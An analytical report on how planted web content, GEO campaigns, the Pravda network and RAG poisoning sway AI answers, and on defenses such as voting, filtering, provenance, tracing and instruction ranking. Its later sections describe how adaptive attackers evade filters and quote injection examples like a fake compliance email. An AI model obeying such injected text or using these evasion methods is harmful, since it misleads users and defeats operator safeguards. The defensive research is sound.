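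This is evidence of an attempt to influence chatbots. The moderators could see the posts and had good reason to suspect the motive, but they didn't measure whether any chatbot's answers changed. They also blamed the decline in the community's quality on growing interest in peptides and on posts written with AI, and some of the posts they banned must have come from ordinary enthusiasts. Microsoft's count of companies that put hidden instructions in summary buttons also doesn't show whether the instructions changed any chatbot's answers.

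The simulation by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov suggests that such posts could work, but a real seller's post has to get past moderators and then show up in a search.

### A smart band that no one makes

China's yearly consumer-rights broadcast on March 15 exposed a similar trade in 2026. In its best-known example, an operator entered a made-up smart band, a wrist-worn health tracker, into a GEO system, which wrote several promotional articles and posted them online. Some AI services then included the band when asked to recommend health trackers, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (roughly, "The information contest behind an AI recommendation", 2026). In a second example, a little-known liquor brand used small websites to publish articles ranking it above Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous brands. Several AI services then listed it among the country's ten best.

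The planted articles must have affected the answers about the smart band, because no service could have recommended it without them. The evidence is weaker for the liquor brand, which is real, because there is no count of how often the services named it beforehand. The newspaper also mentions fake reviews that influenced people buying coffee machines, which would be an effect on decisions, but it gives no sales figures or other details.

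Wang Dingtao, an official of a digital-media industry alliance, told the newspaper that vendors agree with the client on which AI services to target and which questions customers are likely to ask, then write the content and choose where to post it. They ask the AI service about the product before and after posting. If the brand was missing from the first answer and appears in the second as the client wanted, he said, they consider the job basically done. A brand that the service already mentions sometimes can pass this test by luck, especially if the vendor keeps asking until it appears.

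Many of the clients are small or new brands that can't afford advertising on large platforms, and makers of health products and cosmetics are especially interested. Vendors post through paid news sites, which they believe models are more likely to rely on, and through cheaper accounts on web portals. The business continued after the exposé. When reporters looked again in June, vendors had started describing their services as "source management" or as improving how accurately models understand a brand. The $14 purchase by Liu and colleagues shows how cheap such a campaign can be.

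Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at a Chinese government research academy, warned the newspaper about what he called synthetic consensus. Each article in a campaign may look like ordinary marketing, but together they make it seem that many independent sources agree. Later models may retrieve the articles or train on them. Wang Sheng, who works on content licensing at the state news site People's Daily Online, was more skeptical. He pointed out that AI companies clean and rank the content they collect, so a low-quality article may have no effect on a model's answer.

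### Russia's Pravda network

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard believes the network was built to influence chatbots rather than to persuade readers directly. People often call this tactic grooming.

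Academic researchers who ran their own audit that year concluded instead that the main problem was probably the uneven quality of online information. They said chatbots mostly cite such sites when they find a data void, and that the better remedy was more trustworthy coverage of neglected subjects. They called their audit preliminary and narrow.

The two accounts are less opposed than they sound. NewsGuard bases its questions on false claims that are circulating. If the Pravda sites are almost the only ones to have written about a claim, a question about it falls in a data void, and the network may have prompted that question by inventing the claim. An actor who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to look for such gaps. The two accounts still disagree about whether publishing large numbers of articles also changes the answers to questions that reliable outlets have covered well. Testing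 that would require comparing chatbots' answers about false claims that reliable outlets have debunked with their answers about equally prominent false claims that those outlets have ignored.

NewsGuard's later figures don't show whether the Pravda network's influence rose. *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24 percent for claims from the network, but this includes chatbots that didn't answer as well as those that repeated the claim. The figure of more than 28 percent in *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers false news claims in general. NewsGuard also has an interest in the problem because it sells its data to technology companies, though most firms able to run such audits would have a similar interest.

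The Decoder reported that in one test, six of ten chatbots repeated a fabricated story from the Pravda network about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament. Microsoft's Copilot stopped citing the Pravda sites in March 2025 but began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform, instead. Since Copilot cited these posts as sources, retrieval must account for at least part of the network's influence on chatbot answers.

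Newer chatbots seem to handle such claims better. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some of the AI summaries that appear above search results were less reliable. Those summaries reach people who never chose to ask a chatbot. None of these audits measured whether readers believed the false claims or voted differently because of them.

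## Can planted content be filtered out or outvoted?

The moderators of r/Biohackers dealt with suspected sellers by banning two whole subjects, which also shut out ordinary enthusiasts. An AI service faces a similar problem with the pages it fetches. It can try to detect and remove planted text, or it can leave the text in and combine its sources so that a few planted ones can't determine the answer.

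### Fluent text passes a fluency test

A common filter scores each text by its perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model rates the wording. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Some attackers use software that swaps tokens until a retriever ranks the text highly. The result is often gibberish with a very high perplexity, so a filter that drops such text will catch it.

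Someone promoting a supplement can use fluent text instead of gibberish. Zhang and colleagues, who planted praise for invented products in research agents' search results, compared 300 snippets of user posts with promotional text added to 300 untouched snippets of the same length. The snippets with promotion had lower perplexity on average, because a language model wrote the promotion while people wrote the posts.

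The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it rates a randomly chosen planted snippet as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The best of three perplexity-based detectors reached 0.675, but only by treating fluent text as suspicious. Used in the normal direction, which treats less fluent text as suspicious, it would score about 0.325 and mostly throw away honest posts. Reversing the filter wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then penalize anyone who writes well.

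The false passages in the *PoisonedRAG* attack are fluent. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that perplexity filtering scored 0.25 and 0.12 against them on two sets of questions. Deleting duplicate texts didn't help either, because a model had written each passage separately and no two were identical.

### Screening every page with a model

A language model could read each snippet first and judge whether someone planted it. Zhang and colleagues estimated how many model calls this would add for their three research agents, but not how accurate it would be. Screening only pages from sites where the public can post would add 7 to 11 percent, and screening every page would add 33 to 61 percent. A small, specially trained classifier would need less computation, but it would require labeled examples of planted posts, which nobody has collected, and it would always lag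 behind new ways of writing such posts.

False alarms are a bigger problem than cost when planted text is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 snippets are planted. A screen that catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones would also discard about 50 honest snippets. Many of those 50 would come from real customers recommending a product by name, since planted posts look like that too.

### Leaving out sites that anyone can edit

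A service can ignore whole sites instead of judging the individual posts on them. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia and Medium, and ran Co-STORM on all their 176 questions. The agent didn't search further to replace the lost pages, so it used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. Another model graded the reports from 1 to 5, and the mean score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26.

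According to the paper's abstract, blocking harms report quality, but the grade fell by only 0.04. Zhang and colleagues caution that the grade mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, so it would barely change if a report lost a first-hand account from someone who had managed to cancel the same internet contract. Blocking still looks worthwhile for a question about an established drug, since journals and regulators have published plenty about it.

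A fixed list covers only the sites on it. It would have stopped the Medium posts about bixonimania but not the preprints, and Chinese GEO vendors already post on web portals and paid news sites.

### Checking the finished report

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a manipulated report looks unusual by comparing each one with the report that the same agent wrote on the same question without planted text. Average similarity was 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic scored 0.72 to 0.80. Some of that gap is expected because those pairs answered different questions, but a report that gains one recommendation and otherwise stays the same is hard to detect with a similarity check. The check also requires a clean report, and an operator who had one could publish it instead.

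### Pages that are accurate but optimized

GEO is harder to filter out, because a seller can rewrite a page to win citations without adding anything false. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* that fact-checks and perplexity filters have nothing to detect in such a page. The statistics and references that GEO adds are also common on good pages.

One defense, GEO Defender, retrains the reranker. Each training example contains an honest page, a GEO rewrite of that page and a second honest page on the same question. The reranker learns to place both honest pages above the rewrite, and a penalty limits changes to how the two honest pages rank against each other. Another model compares successful and failed answers to compile written advice for the answering model on which sources to rely on.

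Across seven GEO methods and five models, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 50.3 to 6.2 percent, and the system kept 94.1 percent of its use of honest evidence. Those methods aim to win citations, so the averages don't show how well the new reranker would work if a seller could test pages against it and keep the ones that got through. The reranker may also treat honest pages unfairly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that optimization and manipulation differ in intent, not in mechanism, and a reranker can't detect intent, so a clinic that adds sound statistics to its page may drop in the ranking along with the seller.

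### Letting each passage vote

Aggregation doesn't require anyone to identify the planted text. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but can't affect how the model reads the other passages.

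With multiple-choice questions, the answers can simply be votes. Suppose c passages vote for the right answer and r vote for its strongest rival, while the rest abstain or name something else. An attacker controls m passages. The most damaging move is to replace m passages that would have voted for the right answer with m that vote for the rival. The right answer then has c − m votes and the rival has r + m, so the right answer wins if

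c − m > r + m, or equivalently c − r > 2m

With ten passages, c = 7 and r = 1, the right answer still wins 5 votes to 3 if an attacker controls two passages, but the vote ties at 4 to 4 if the attacker controls three. The guarantee holds however the planted passages are worded, so it covers hidden instructions as well as false claims, even from an attacker who knows exactly how the system works.

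The formula assumes that the attacker can choose which passages to replace. An attacker who can only add pages has less power, because the new pages push out the lowest-ranked passages, regardless of their content. For that case, Xiang and colleagues count the votes of the passages sure to remain and require a lead of more than m. Suppose the three lowest-ranked passages in the example are the two that vote for neither answer and one that supports the right answer. After three pages are added, the right answer still leads 6 to 4.

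Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from the answer based on each passage and counts each keyword once per passage. It keeps the common keywords and has the model write a final answer from those alone. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages from Google Search. The certified figure is the score the system is guaranteed to reach on the test questions when one passage is planted, whatever that passage contains.

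| Task | Undefended, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | Certified with one planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, RealtimeQA questions | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

In tests of two kinds of attack on two models, the attacks did less damage than the certified figures allow for. They produced the attacker's answer at most 15 percent of the time against the defended systems, compared with 37 to 100 percent against the undefended ones. Computing the certified share requires the clean passages and the correct answers, so it can be used to grade the defense on a test set, but a service couldn't display it beside a live answer.

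RobustRAG lost little accuracy on questions in these tests, but other teams found much larger losses. When Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested it for *TrustRAG* with GPT-4o and no attack, accuracy on Natural Questions was 45 percent, compared with 76 percent for the undefended system. On HotpotQA, it was 54 percent compared with 82. HotpotQA questions often require facts from two documents, and a passage with only half of the answer doesn't produce a useful vote on its own.

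The protection also depends on how many passages support the correct answer. For most ordinary questions that one team examined, fewer than three of the top five did. If two passages support the correct answer and none supports a rival (c = 2, r = 0), replacing one of the two ties the vote. These guarantees also assume that the attacker controls only a small share of the passages. Xiang and colleagues mainly tested one planted passage in ten, and the certified figure fell to zero at five in ten. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method with a provable guarantee, is tested by default with one planted passage in eight.

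### Defenses that fall back on the model's memory

TrustRAG is designed to handle cases where planted texts outnumber genuine ones. Passages written for the same false answer tend to have similar embeddings, so TrustRAG sorts the retrieved texts into two clusters and drops a cluster if its embeddings are unusually close together. The model then writes out relevant information from its training, compares it with the remaining texts and chooses the more reliable account.

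Clustering needs more than one planted text to work. With one planted text in five, clustering alone left the attacker with a 50 percent success rate on Natural Questions. Adding the comparison with the model's own knowledge reduced that to 9 percent. When every retrieved text was planted, the full system still answered 83 percent of the questions correctly, so those answers must have come from the model's training.

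ShieldRAG (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second search. It first drops passages that share unusually many or unusually few words with the question, then gets a candidate answer from each remaining passage. Next, it searches for evidence on each candidate, excluding the passages that suggested the candidates. The model weighs this new evidence together with what it learned in training. Wei and colleagues planted five texts per question, drawn from three kinds of attack, and tested each defense with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions per set. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer.

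| Defense | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 64% | 66% |
| RobustRAG | 84% | 58% | 56% |
| TrustRAG | 21% | 13% | 14% |
| ShieldRAG | 14% | 5% | 10% |

RobustRAG's poor result is no surprise, because the system retrieved only five passages and planted texts could make up most of them. ShieldRAG's second search may have benefited because the attacker was limited to five planted texts. An attacker with 20 would have plenty left for the second search to find.

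These question sets also favor any defense that uses the model's memory. In the same study, GPT-4o answered 82 to 94 percent of the questions correctly without any documents. A model has no such memory of a product launched last month. Relying on memory can also cause errors when the documents are right and the model is out of date, and outdated memory is one of the main reasons to use retrieval.

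### Attackers who know about the defense

Most tests of a defense use attacks that other researchers designed before the defense existed. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) criticizes judging defenses by how many known attacks they stop. It compares four matched answers to each question so that it also counts any harm the defense does to answers nobody attacked.

TriShieldRAG shows that testing a defense against known attacks can be misleading. It screens documents as they enter the collection, reranks the retrieved ones by a trust score, and has models from three vendors vote on the answer. Against the original *PoisonedRAG* texts, it cut the attack's success rate from 79 to 1 percent. Mohanty and colleagues then simulated an attacker who had read that the entry screen relied on spotting a copy of the user's question. They kept the same false claims but left out the question and gave each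 document a plausible title. All 500 documents they tried got past the screen, and the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent on a system with no defense.

Other defenses have had less dramatic results. *Through the Stealth Lens* tests a filter based on the model's attention mechanism. *ReliabilityRAG* looks for a set of documents that don't contradict one another, favoring those that rank higher in the search. Xiang and colleagues deliberately ignored rank because attackers can manipulate it. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) presents FilterRAG, which removes texts with statistical properties typical of planted ones.

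| Defense | What the informed attacker did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldRAG | Rewrote texts up to ten times per question to fit the word-overlap filter | Success rose from 20% to 27% |
| Attention filter, *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) | Used software to optimize the texts, on 20 questions per set | 22% success on average, 35% at most |
| *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) | Tried to avoid contradicting the other documents | Got through more often but did less harm |
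| TrustRAG | Varied the texts or removed the question, without optimizing against the defense | 1% to 11% success |
| FilterRAG | No such test, according to Mohanty and colleagues | Unknown |

The ShieldRAG attacker knew the filter's exact limits but didn't try to defeat the second search or the final comparison, so 27 percent is probably not the worst case. RobustRAG is the only one of these defenses with a published guarantee that holds however clever the attacker is, though the guarantee depends on how many passages the attacker controls.

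### Where the vote goes wrong

Voting can fail in a data void, where there may be no honest passages to outvote a planted one. RobustRAG keeps a keyword if it appears in at least min(0.2n, 3) of the separate answers, where n is the number of passages that gave any answer. If all ten passages answer, a keyword needs support from two. If nine passages say nothing about an obscure supplement and one planted post praises it, n is 1, the threshold is 0.2, and the post alone decides the answer. Xiang and colleagues lowered the threshold for small n so that questions with few sources would still get an answer. A service could require three supporting passages, but it would then refuse many honest questions about little-known subjects. A determined seller could also meet that quota, since the vendor that Liu and colleagues paid $14 placed 13 posts.

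Product recommendations are vulnerable even when many people have reviewed the products, because honest reviewers disagree. Suppose that three of ten reviews recommend the same mattress and the other seven each recommend a different one. If planted reviews for an unknown mattress replace two of those three, it wins with two votes, because every other mattress has one. It may not need to win, since an answer that lists several options could include it.

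Voting also offers little protection when the models share the same information. Mohanty and colleagues gave three models the same retrieved passages and found that the models agreed with one another more as more of the text became false. When all of the text was planted, agreement reached 0.96 on a scale where 1 is unanimous, and about 99 percent of the answers were wrong. The researchers conclude that independence comes from isolation, not from using models from different vendors.

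Reading passages separately doesn't make their authors independent, though. The m in the voting formula counts every passage that one party controls, even if they appear under different names. Suppose ten articles on a menopause drug have different bylines, but one company's contractor drafted eight of them. The company's message would win by 8 votes to 2. Someone who trusted the bylines would calculate that the result could withstand two corrupted passages, so the rule would protect the company's message from correction. Counting the eight articles as one source would reverse the result, but that requires knowing who drafted them.

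Even a correct record of authorship wouldn't help against the propagandist who forwards only the unfavorable studies. Five independent teams did those five studies honestly. A majority vote among them would still go five to nothing against a treatment that works, because it would leave out the fifteen studies the reader never received.

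## Does knowing where a document came from protect the decision?

A voting system can count eight articles by one contractor as a single source only if it has their provenance, the record of where each document came from, who made and paid for it, and what has happened to it since. "Provenance tracking" can refer to quite different practices. A publisher can attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The operator of an AI system can record which passage led to which sentence or action. Journals, registries and databases also keep facts about a document's standing, such as its funding, authors, trial registration and any retraction.

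### A signature on the file

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a camera or editing program writes a manifest, a set of statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. It ties the manifest to the file cryptographically, typically through a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links that key to its owner. Anyone can run a validator, a program that recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature. The check should fail if someone has altered the manifest or the protected parts of the file.

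A valid signature means that the holder of a particular key signed these statements and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't certify that the statements are true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out, and a legitimate company can sign a misleading one. Checking the signature also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026).

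A missing manifest proves very little, because signing is optional and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it. In a forum thread about a supplement, neither a seller praising it nor the honest customers have a file to sign. A RAG system would also lose the manifest when it cuts a document into chunks, unless its operator checked the signature first and stored the result with every chunk.

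The standard also has trouble with the narrower job of detecting changes. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that validators don't have to check whether a certificate's issuer has revoked it. Adam Horshack had shown that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, an Adobe tool still reported the image's signature as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid. The researchers also replaced the timestamp on one image and the location on another without detection. A third image, from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State, passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file was unchanged.

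They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Better engineering could fix most of these faults, but a signed statement could still be false.

### From a wrong answer back to a passage

A citation may not show which passage led to a sentence, because a model can write the answer first and attach a plausible source afterward. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) called this post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for it by copying four words of a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, then asking the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

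The citation moved in this way for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3 percent on a set based on web pages. The model was small (Qwen2.5 7B), and larger ones may do better. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers cited no more faithfully.

Asking a model which document mattered most is also unreliable. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, asked Llama 3.1 70B this for 200 questions, then removed each document in turn to see which removal changed the model's answer most. The model had named that document on 26 percent of the questions. Guessing would have been right about 11 percent of the time, since each question had about nine documents.

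Removing text and running the model again is a better way to find the cause of a wrong answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a tool that saves the exact text the model received. In the paper's example, a system answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One passage correctly names Canberra, another says that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a planted third says that Sydney is the capital. The tool hides one passage at a time and reruns the question. Hiding the planted passage stops the error, so the tool searches that passage for the shortest stretch of text that stops the error when hidden. The operator can then delete a phrase and keep the rest of the document.

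The same approach should work for an agent's actions. In the earlier hijacked-inbox example, an investigator could hide the marketing email and rerun the request several times. If the agent stopped marking the deadline message as read, the marketing email was the likely cause.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a tool that starts from a user's report of a wrong answer. It uses a model to judge whether each retrieved text pushes toward that answer, removes the texts that do, and repeats the search until it has a full set of harmless ones. If the system still gives the wrong answer with those texts, the error probably came from the system's own model. Against three attacks, the tool classified 97.4 to 99.6 percent of texts correctly.

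RAGForensics did much worse when the planted texts contained instructions that misled the judging model. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it missed 79 or 87 percent of the planted texts in one such attack, depending on the question set. The paper's own tool, RAGOrigin, scores each text instead of asking a model for a verdict. The score is based on three measurements: how similar the text is to the question, how well it predicts the question's wording, and how well it predicts the wrong answer. RAGOrigin then sorts the texts into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring group as planted.

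In the main tests, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3 percent of legitimate texts and missed at most about 1 percent of planted ones. Removing the flagged texts cut the attacks' success rates from 69–100 percent to at most 1 percent. Each trace took about two seconds and cost no more than $0.0004.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's output to the parts of a long input that influenced it. It uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each word of the output draws on each part of the input, and it works on any kind of long input. On one set of questions, 95 percent of the texts it flagged were malicious, and it found 95 percent of the malicious texts. An older method, TracLLM, scored 80 percent on both measures and took more than 100 seconds per case, compared with about 10 for AttnTrace. In a scientific paper, AttnTrace also located a hidden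 instruction that had manipulated an AI-written review.

All these tools need someone to notice a bad answer first. *TracLLM* (2025) suggests that this could be a user, a developer, fact-checking software or an attack detector. But a customer who buys a mediocre mattress because of a planted post may never suspect anything. Li and colleagues add that tracing, like fact-checking, isn't designed for accurate pages optimized to get cited. The published accuracy figures also come mostly from cases where researchers knew an attack had succeeded. An operator who traced every complaint would also investigate many ordinary errors, and might delete honest documents.

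### Checking for retractions

The three offline models that Thelwall tested missed most retracted papers, but they seldom reported a retraction that hadn't happened. When shown titles and abstracts of unretracted papers, they made this mistake in 28 of about 48,800 answers.

Even this low false-alarm rate matters, because retractions are rare. Suppose journals have retracted 100 of 100,000 papers. The best model, which detected 18 percent of retracted papers, would flag 18 of them and, at that false-alarm rate, about 57 sound papers, so only about one flag in four would be right. The models often supported false alarms with invented retraction notices that included a journal name and detailed reasons. Judging the research itself didn't help either, since all three models reported "clear errors" in most of the published papers they read.

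Software can avoid this problem by looking up each paper in a list such as the Retraction Watch Database instead of relying on a model's training. The list is incomplete, and Retraction Watch asks readers to report missing retractions. A lookup also can't reveal a problem that the journal hasn't yet acted on.

### What the records would have shown about glyphosate

The ghostwritten review of Monsanto's weed killer would have passed most of these checks. If the journal had signed the file with a sound signature system when it published the review in 2000, the file would still verify today, because nobody has altered the article. The manifest would probably have named the three academics as the article's creators, because the journal believed they had written it.

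A trace would also have been accurate. If an AI system had told a farmer that glyphosate was safe, the trace could have led to a peer-reviewed article in a toxicology journal, which would have reassured most people who followed the trace. A retraction check would have found nothing until November 2025.

Only knowing who drafted the article would have helped, and that information stayed in Monsanto's files until 2017. For eight more years, readers could find it only outside the journal's own record. A database of authorship could have carried a warning in 2017, but only if its editors were willing to record a claim that Monsanto denied.

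Good provenance records can show where a document came from, whether anyone has changed it, and whether it relies on the same source as another document. They can't show that its conclusion is true or that a reader has all the relevant evidence, although trial registries help with the second problem.

### Five reports or one author

Dependence between sources can matter more than the quality of any one of them. Suppose five reports each favor a claim by three to one, meaning that each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, a reader who starts undecided should multiply the odds:

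3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

The odds are then 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6 percent. If one author wrote all five from the same evidence, four of them add nothing, so the odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent.

A reader usually doesn't know which case applies, and even a small suspicion makes a large difference. Suppose a report favors the claim 75 percent of the time if it is true and 25 percent if it is false, and let s be the chance that one author wrote all five. The odds after reading five favorable reports are

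[(1 − s) × 0.75⁵ + s × 0.75] / [(1 − s) × 0.25⁵ + s × 0.25]

| Chance that one author wrote all five | Odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 243 to 1 |
| 1% | 70 to 1 |
| 10% | 11 to 1 |
| 50% | 4 to 1 |
| 100% | 3 to 1 |

The odds fall so quickly because five independent reports would all favor a false claim only about one time in 1,000, while five reports by a single author would do so one time in four. Unanimous support is therefore a reason to suspect a common author. Once a reader suspects this, more reports barely help, and a record that rules out a common author helps more than several further reports would.

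Language models don't seem to reliably give less weight to repeated copies of the same document. Naphade gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers. Different documents changed the answer in 63 to 68 percent of cases, while paraphrased copies of a single document changed it in 70 to 77 percent. When the answer changed, it took slightly more paraphrases than different documents, so the models may have given each copy a little less weight.

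*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models discount exact repetition, although Schuster and colleagues had found that identical tables shifted answers strongly. A GEO vendor can easily paraphrase its text, so a system that removes only exact copies would miss much of the problem.

### What reliability scores cost new sources

Since authorship is often unknown, some systems score sources by type instead. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight:

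score = similarity × reliability weight

The weights for each source type were set by judgment: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The method was tested with ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of them planted. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48 to 72 percent, but the share of planted documents fell only from 32 to 28 percent, and it rose on two of the questions. The planted documents were correctly labeled as low-quality sources. An attacker who could label a document as peer-reviewed would avoid the penalty.

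*ReliabilityRAG* can use search rank to judge a document's reliability, on the theory that the top positions are the hardest for an attacker to reach. In one reported test with GPT-4o-mini, it answered 76 percent of questions correctly without an attack, 76 percent when the lowest-ranked of ten documents contained a hidden instruction, and 70 percent when the top-ranked one did. The undefended system scored 77, 64 and 49 percent in the same conditions. Rank offers less protection in a data void, where a planted page can easily come first.

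Both approaches put new and unofficial sources at a disadvantage. With the weights above, a blog post with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.45, while a journal article with a similarity of 0.50 scores 0.475 and ranks higher. The blog post might be the first account of a side effect that no journal has covered yet. The weights also penalize honest labeling, because a page that its publisher labels as AI-generated scores lower than one whose origin is left unknown.

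Scores that change with experience don't necessarily fix this. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) raises a source's score when users' feedback indicates that it contributed to correct answers, but a source that the system seldom retrieves has few chances to raise its score. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tried updating their weights with simulated feedback. After ten questions, the weights for government pages and journals had risen, while those for blogs and unknown sources had not changed.

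In 2017, the system would have given the glyphosate review the top weight of 0.95 and a blog post explaining the newly released Monsanto emails a weight of 0.50. If both were equally similar to the query, it would have ranked the review above the evidence that Monsanto had written it.

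## Can an agent be built so that untrusted text cannot direct it?

A low reliability score makes an agent less likely to read a page, but it doesn't stop an agent that does read the page from obeying an order hidden in the text. Defenses against such orders range from a warning in the prompt to designs in which the part that plans the agent's actions never receives outside text.

Many of the results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack software, where emails, files and web pages can contain injected instructions. A defense has to be measured by both the share of attacks that succeed and the share of harmless tasks the agent still completes, because an agent could block every attack by refusing every task.

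### Marking text and ranking instructions

A developer can put all outside text between special markers, or encode it in an unusual way, and tell the model to treat it only as information. This takes few resources and does little harm to ordinary tasks, but it does little to stop attacks. In tests with GPT-4o-mini for *AgentSys* (2026), attacks succeeded 30.7 percent of the time with no defense, and marking barely lowered that rate. *Kairos* (2026) found that on one benchmark, prompt-based defenses lowered the attack success rate by at most 10.2 percentage points.

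Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source, an approach OpenAI proposed in a paper discussed by Willison (2024). OpenAI now ranks system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output, which includes web pages. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training exercises that each pair a simple rule, such as answering only "Yes" or "No", with a lower-ranked message meant to make the model break it. A short program checks the result. After training, GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95. It also resisted injected instructions better on two benchmarks and refused fewer harmless requests, but its win rate in ordinary chat against an older model fell from 0.71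 to 0.66.

The ranking only settles conflicts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hotel description that includes the words "always book this hotel". This instruction does not clearly conflict with a user's request for a hotel in Paris. Trained resistance may also weaken on unfamiliar tasks. In *AgentDyn* (2026), attacks on a model that Meta had trained to resist injection succeeded 1.9 percent of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0 percent of the time on a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

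### Detectors and confirmation

In the *AgentSys* tests, a separate detector for injected instructions cut the attack success rate from 30.7 to 6.8 percent, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 63.5 to 40.6 percent.

Detectors have the most trouble with instructions that resemble ordinary business messages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that reads like a routine follow-up about a restructuring and states that the recipient's assistant is fully authorized to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In 2025 tests, the attack worked on ChatGPT half the time. OpenAI judges that detecting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

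Asking the user to approve each important action gives a person the chance to stop an injected order before it takes effect. If ChatGPT detects that the agent is about to send information from the conversation to an outside party, it either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Users are likely to pay less attention to each request if the agent asks often. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful user can miss data hidden in an email as non-printing characters.

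### What happened when attackers adapted

Like some filters for planted claims, these defenses do much worse against attackers who know about them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defenses against injection and related attacks. For most of them, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Against attackers who adapted, most failed more than 90 percent of the time. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), an earlier study tested eight injection defenses and got past each one more than half the time.

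*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that leaked no secrets, in 15,000 attacks, used an ordinary program to check each reply before the user received it. Such a check is much easier to write for a known secret than for a misleading claim.

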